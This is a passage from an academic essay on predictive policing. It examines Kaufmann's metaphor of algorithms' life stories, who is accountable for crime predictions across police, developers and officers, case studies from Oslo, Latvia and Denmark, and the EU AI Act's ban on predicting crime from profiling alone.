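Officers also differ in how seriously they take recorded data. Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne (2025), in *Negotiating digital traces*, studied two Norwegian police districts and found that officers rejected, ignored, adopted or negotiated the information in the records. Gut feeling still influenced what they entered in the intelligence register. The police also tended to collect information that was easy to get and to connect it to people and problems they knew. These habits could help gaps like the one between the two invented districts persist even if nobody intended them to.

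### The limits of a life story

The life story is a useful way to order this material because it includes what happened before the software arrived at the police station, and Kaufmann found many of the important decisions in that earlier period. She apologises in an endnote for using "a rather standard model of a life story" and says that the real process is not always linear.

Some of Kaufmann's wording suggests that algorithms have minds, which nothing in the interviews establishes. She has sections on an algorithm's "adolescence" and "graduation", calls algorithms "eager learners" with good "concentration skills", and writes that they can "provoke quarrels with their teachers". In the quarrel that interviewee A described, officers disagreed with a map. The computer varied its parameters millions of times because programmers had set up that procedure, not because it was eager. "Learning"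 is a standard technical term for this, but words like "eager" and "adolescence" could easily lead readers to believe more about algorithms than Kaufmann argues.

In Kaufmann's own evidence, officers dispute an algorithm's output and developers supply new data long after its supposed graduation. This also counts against the metaphor, which suggests that an algorithm gradually leaves its makers behind, as a child does. The cycle that Egbert and Leese draw fits better. Data lead to analysis, then to maps and memos, then to patrols, and the patrols change the conditions in which police collect the next data.

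Kaufmann has kept the language of life in later work. Her book *Making Information Matter* proposes a method for studying information practices as a living process and develops it through four case studies, according to Taster's (2024) review. The metaphor is less likely to mislead when applied to data, since few readers will think that data such as a burglary report has a mind.

"Who connects the dots?" is weakest where Kaufmann asks whether algorithms die. She takes death to mean that an algorithm stops computing, and calls this "the ultimate unknown", partly because the answer "is not computable" and someone has to run the algorithm to find out. Her source is interviewee B, who seems to have had the halting problem in mind. No single program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If such a checker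 existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would then run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong in either case.

The result rules out a general test that can tell whether any program will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will. For example, a program that scores 500 boxes on a map once and then sorts them will stop. Running a program is not a reliable way to find out, because one that has run for a year might stop tomorrow.

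Kaufmann adds that an algorithm's influence does not depend on whether it is still running, since its results may continue to structure police work after it has been replaced. If the police in the invented example buy new software, its programmers will probably train it on the reports that officers wrote while following the old map.

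## Who answers for a prediction that many hands made

If officers stop a driver because software marked the street as risky, the driver may want somebody to explain why. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. When the inspector general examined the Los Angeles police's use of PredPol, the police were the actor and the inspector general was the forum.

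Being accountable for an outcome differs from causing it and from being blamed for it. A report form can change a forecast, but a court cannot question a form. An officer who gives a good reason for a stop has answered for it and deserves no blame, and the public may blame a programmer whom nobody has questioned.

Kaufmann offers no theory of accountability and uses the word only in passing. The book's editors, Leese and Hoijtink, raise the issue more directly by asking who would be accountable if machines decided who counted as a military target or a potential terrorist. They reply that machines rarely do this alone. That eases the worry about machines acting alone, but it leaves the problem that when many people contribute to a result, each can blame the others.

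### What the interviewees said about responsibility

Interviewee I, a developer, told Kaufmann that cleaning up the data and the algorithm would reduce predictive accuracy and leave everybody "equally worse off". The developer left it to policy makers to judge whether that was a good trade, saying, "I don't make that decision." Kaufmann remarks that this developer was deeply involved in the decisions but saw no role in this one.

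Interviewee I was partly right, because elected officials have a better claim than a software company to decide how much accuracy a city should give up for fairness. But they can't choose until someone shows them the options and how each would affect accuracy and fairness, and developers are usually the people who can run the tests to find out. If officials never ask, the developers' existing setting becomes the policy. The interviewee also took the measure of accuracy for granted. In the example of the two districts, correcting for missing reports would have made the forecast truer but made it look less accurate by that measure.

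Interviewee D, a police officer, said that whatever the police do to citizens is "based on a higher level of knowledge". Kaufmann thinks this belief, with help from the algorithm, creates a sense of accountability, and adds that people often forget how many choices went into the knowledge. But officers can feel accountable without being accountable. D has a justification ready but mentions nobody who could test it, and an officer who trusts the software's predictions over their own judgment may stop looking for other reasons.

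The interviewees also disagreed about whether officers need an explanation. E thought they didn't, as long as the result was good. A wanted officers to see the reasons so they could judge their relevance. H thought reasons would help an officer give better advice to someone whose flat had been burgled, and warned that when the parameters are hidden, "it's harder for people then to question those patterns".

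A and H have the better case, because it is hard to tell whether preventive policing worked. Suppose the software marks a street, officers patrol it, and no burglary happens. The patrol may have deterred a burglar, or no burglar may have planned to come. The outcome is the same either way, so an officer who wants to know whether the alert made sense has to examine the reasons for it.

Interviewee C objected that if developers published the algorithm, it "wouldn't make any sense to the people reading it". That is probably true of the code, but officers don't need it. A sentence such as "Two break-ins through back doors within 300 metres since Friday" would be enough for them to check an alert from a simple system like PRECOBS. The objection is stronger for more complex models, since a sentence that short could leave out most of what produced the score.

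### Does shared agency mean that nobody answers?

The worry about shared agency is easier to assess as an argument:

1. Accountability requires an actor whom a forum can identify and question.
2. Many people and things produce a crime prediction together.
3. Forms, datasets and algorithms cannot explain or justify anything.
4. So nobody answers for the prediction.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They show at most that no single person can answer for the whole prediction. To conclude that nobody can answer for it at all, we would have to assume that people can answer only for things they made entirely by themselves, which we don't believe in other cases. After a bridge collapses, investigators question the engineer about the design and the inspector about the last inspection, although neither built the bridge.

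In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He was dissatisfied with putting all the responsibility on whoever is at the top or spreading it over the whole group, because both ignore what particular people did. He argued for judging officials individually, by asking whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. On this view, a programmer who didn't know that a data-cleaning program was deleting burglary reports might have an excuse, but not if checking for such deletions was part of the job.

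Jane Bennett drew a more cautious lesson from the 2003 blackout. If agency is spread over companies, power lines and brush fires, she argued, we should hesitate to blame any single one of them. She would have liked to name deregulation and corporate greed as the real culprits, but felt able to say only that corporations are one place where reform could help. She still wanted people to look for the sources of harm, and to look more widely.

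Her advice is sensible if the aim is to find one culprit, but it would be a poor reason to question nobody, which might benefit a power company. The official American and Canadian inquiry faulted the Ohio company FirstEnergy for failing to manage the trees near its lines, and it could do so without claiming that trees explained the whole blackout.

Sometimes the wrong person answers for an automated system's failure. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the system's human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation, even if the operator had little control. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots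 lost control. She argued that the focus on the pilots' mistakes drew attention away from how automation had shaped their work.

In predictive policing, the patrol officer is the person most exposed to this. Kaufmann reports that interviewee C expected officers to check whether algorithms meet national standards on "civil liberties or human rights". An officer who sees only a coloured box on a map cannot do this, but would be the obvious person to blame if the predictions turned out to be discriminatory. Officers can also use the software to deflect blame, by saying that the computer sent them. That may explain why they were in the street, but they still need their own grounds for stopping somebody there.

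### Whom to ask about what

Kaufmann's account of the stages can serve the opposite purpose from the one the sceptics fear. If we know who contributed what, we also know whom to question about it. She does not draw this conclusion herself, so the following table is an inference from her chapter:

| Decision | Who can answer | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| To forecast burglary and not another crime | Police leaders who ordered the software | The order and the reasons for it |
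| To write up an incident or leave it out | The officer and a supervisor | Reports, and calls that never led to one |
| To delete or reclassify data | Whoever cleaned the database | A log of changes, with reasons |
| To trade accuracy against fairness | Officials, using the developers' figures | Test results for each option |
| To put the software into use | Police managers | Tests on new data |
| To send a patrol | The shift commander | The alert, its reasons and the order |
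| To stop a person | The officer | Grounds apart from the map |

The algorithm doesn't appear in the middle column, because people chose its measure of success and decided its results were good enough to use. The right-hand column is harder to fill. For example, Interviewee D's colleagues cleaned their data without a set procedure and might not have been able to say later what they had deleted.

A table like this could also help people avoid questions by passing them to someone else. The officer refers the driver to the commander, who refers them to the vendor, who says that the police supplied the data. To prevent this, one organisation has to answer for the whole process, which Bovens's definition allows. The police force is the best candidate, because it can refuse to buy software from a company that won't open its records. Given Aradau's point about unequal power, it would also be unfair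 to treat the rows as equal. A patrol officer can explain a stop but usually has no say in what the software predicts.

### Can officers question what they are given?

In the volume edited by Galis and colleagues, Pernille Skjevrak and Helene Gundhus describe how the Oslo police compiled the lists of green, yellow and red names. Analysts searched three police registers for people under 18 who had been involved in a "negative incident", and marked them green. Yellow meant an under-18 who seemed to draw others into crime, and red meant an adult who seemed to be a criminal role model. The analysts did most of this manually, moving the data into a spreadsheet, cleaning it, and judging for themselves what counted as negative. One of them pointed out that a person could be in a register just for having been near an incident.

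The analysts then gave each green candidate one point for each of eight risk indicators, such as parents who lived apart, a relative with a criminal record, or violence at home. In 2019 they listed 66 green candidates, of whom 16 scored four points or more. The prevention officers visited 50 young people at home, including one who wasn't on the list, so at least 34 of those visited had scored below four or had no score. The officers could see the scores but mostly disregarded them. The unit treated the number of visits, and how quickly officers made them, as signs of success.

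Yet Skjevrak and Gundhus also conclude that the project made the assessments more accountable. Before it began, officers had kept what they knew about young people in binders, on sticky notes or in their heads. One officer asked to look through a colleague's folder and was refused. With the lists, a manager could at least see who had assessed whom and on what basis. This accountability was within the police, and it gave the families who received the visits no obvious place to challenge them.

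Latvian officers have a more limited role in checking speed-camera penalties. The cameras record past offences rather than predicting anything in the ordinary sense, but they show how little a human check can involve. Emils Kilis and Anda Adamsone-Fiskovica, who interviewed 22 people for their chapter in the same volume, explain that the system reads the number plate and drafts a penalty, which an officer then checks and approves or discards. The officer doesn't consider mitigating circumstances, and the driver has no chance to explain them at the roadside. Because the camera identifies the vehicle and not the driver, the owner pays regardless of who was driving.

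Karlsson (2024) found in *The Digital Leviathan* that Denmark's police platform, POL-INTEL, moved discretion up the hierarchy. About 1,200 people, mainly analysts and managers, can use the version with maps and analytical tools. The rest of the country's 10,000 or so officers have only a search function. Analysts can't give patrols orders, so they try to persuade them with maps. The chief of a dispatch centre said that officers understand more easily why they should drive somewhere when "the area is completely red". An analyst who makes a map to persuade officers is likely to leave out the doubts they would need to know about to disagree.

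The Danish police use an auditing system called Munin to log every action on the platform, about 22 million entries a week. A police data protection officer told Karlsson that checks on more than 1,500 users in 2018 had found 19 whose behaviour looked abnormal, and that eight cases had led to criminal proceedings. The log is good evidence about improper searches, but it can't be used to check whether the information in the platform is true. One man who asked the police for their record of a stop learned that they had none.

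Another man, Nicholas, told Karlsson that officers had charged him with possessing an illegal weapon after finding pepper spray in a female friend's jacket in his car. For the next six months, he said, officers who stopped him waited for a second car and approached with their hands on their weapons. Karlsson infers that they had seen the entry about a weapon but not the circumstances. Karlsson relies mainly on Nicholas's account, so the officers may have had other reasons. If Karlsson is right, the officers could not have questioned the entry, because the screen did not show the circumstances that would have cast doubt on it.

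Denmark also has a forum for complaints, the Independent Police Complaints Authority, set up in 2012. Nicholas said his complaints to it failed because he couldn't name the officers or give the number plates of their cars. A human rights lawyer told Karlsson that in one case the authority had shown officers a video of an arrest before interviewing them, which let them fit their account to the footage. A more transparent algorithm would not have helped in either case, because the problems were unidentified officers and a weak procedure.

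Kaufmann comes closest to discussing accountability in her afterword to the 2025 volume. She asks how people make predictions intelligible, and to whom, because how they present knowledge about the future affects decisions and accountability. She writes that a failure to convey this knowledge is "most often the source of undesired effects". Intelligibility matters, since nobody can justify a decision they don't understand, but "most often" seems too strong given this evidence. The Oslo analysts supplied scores, and the officers visited low scorers anyway. Kaufmann says that Latvian officers can't fully understand how the camera system works, but even an officer who did couldn't excuse a driver who was rushing to a hospital. Officers also need the authority to decide differently, and somebody has to be able to ask why they did or didn't.

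### The word "solely" in the EU's AI Act

Under European law, whether police may use an AI system to predict crime can now depend on what such officers do. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person, or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Irena Barkane and Lolita Buka, legal scholars at the University of Latvia, explain in the 2025 volume that the first draft in 2021 contained no such ban. They add that police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

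The ban covers risk assessments "of natural persons", so software that scores only streets, as PredPol's maps do, falls outside it. The Act's explanatory text gives the similar example of customs officers who use known trafficking routes to predict where they will find drugs. Using a person's address to predict that he will offend would come much closer to the ban, because the text lists place of residence among the characteristics that cannot be the sole basis for such a prediction.

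Suppose a program gives a young man a high score because of his age, address and debts, and the police visit him because of that score. The ban is meant for this kind of case. Now suppose an officer has to approve every score first. If the officer approves them all without looking further, the assessment still rests solely on the profile. If the officer had a witness who saw the man at a burglary and used the score only as support, the exception could apply. Both files would show a score and an officer's approval, so to tell the cases apart, a court would have to find out what else the officer knew, and perhaps how often that officer had rejected a score.

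In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under data protection law that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if lenders relied heavily on that score. The AI Act is worded differently, but a court that reasoned the same way would consider how heavily an officer relied on a prediction, even if the officer had signed off on the decision.

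Barkane and Buka conclude that the exceptions are so broad that the police could almost always justify using predictive systems. This may be too pessimistic, because the exception requires facts linked to a crime, not just human involvement. The ban's effect depends largely on how strong those facts have to be. It would restrict the police very little if a court accepted an entry like the ones in Oslo, which might record only that someone had been nearby.

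Barkane and Buka also write that the Act has no rules on remedies for individuals, which overstates the problem. Article 85 lets people complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 86 gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation. Their criticism of secrecy is better supported, because the police register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

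Police systems that predict individual offending but fall outside the ban generally count as high-risk. Their developers and users will have to meet further duties, such as managing risks and assessing the effects on fundamental rights before use, which would create some of the records in the table above. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The ban already applies, but much of the evidence about how officers use these systems would come from the postponed duties.
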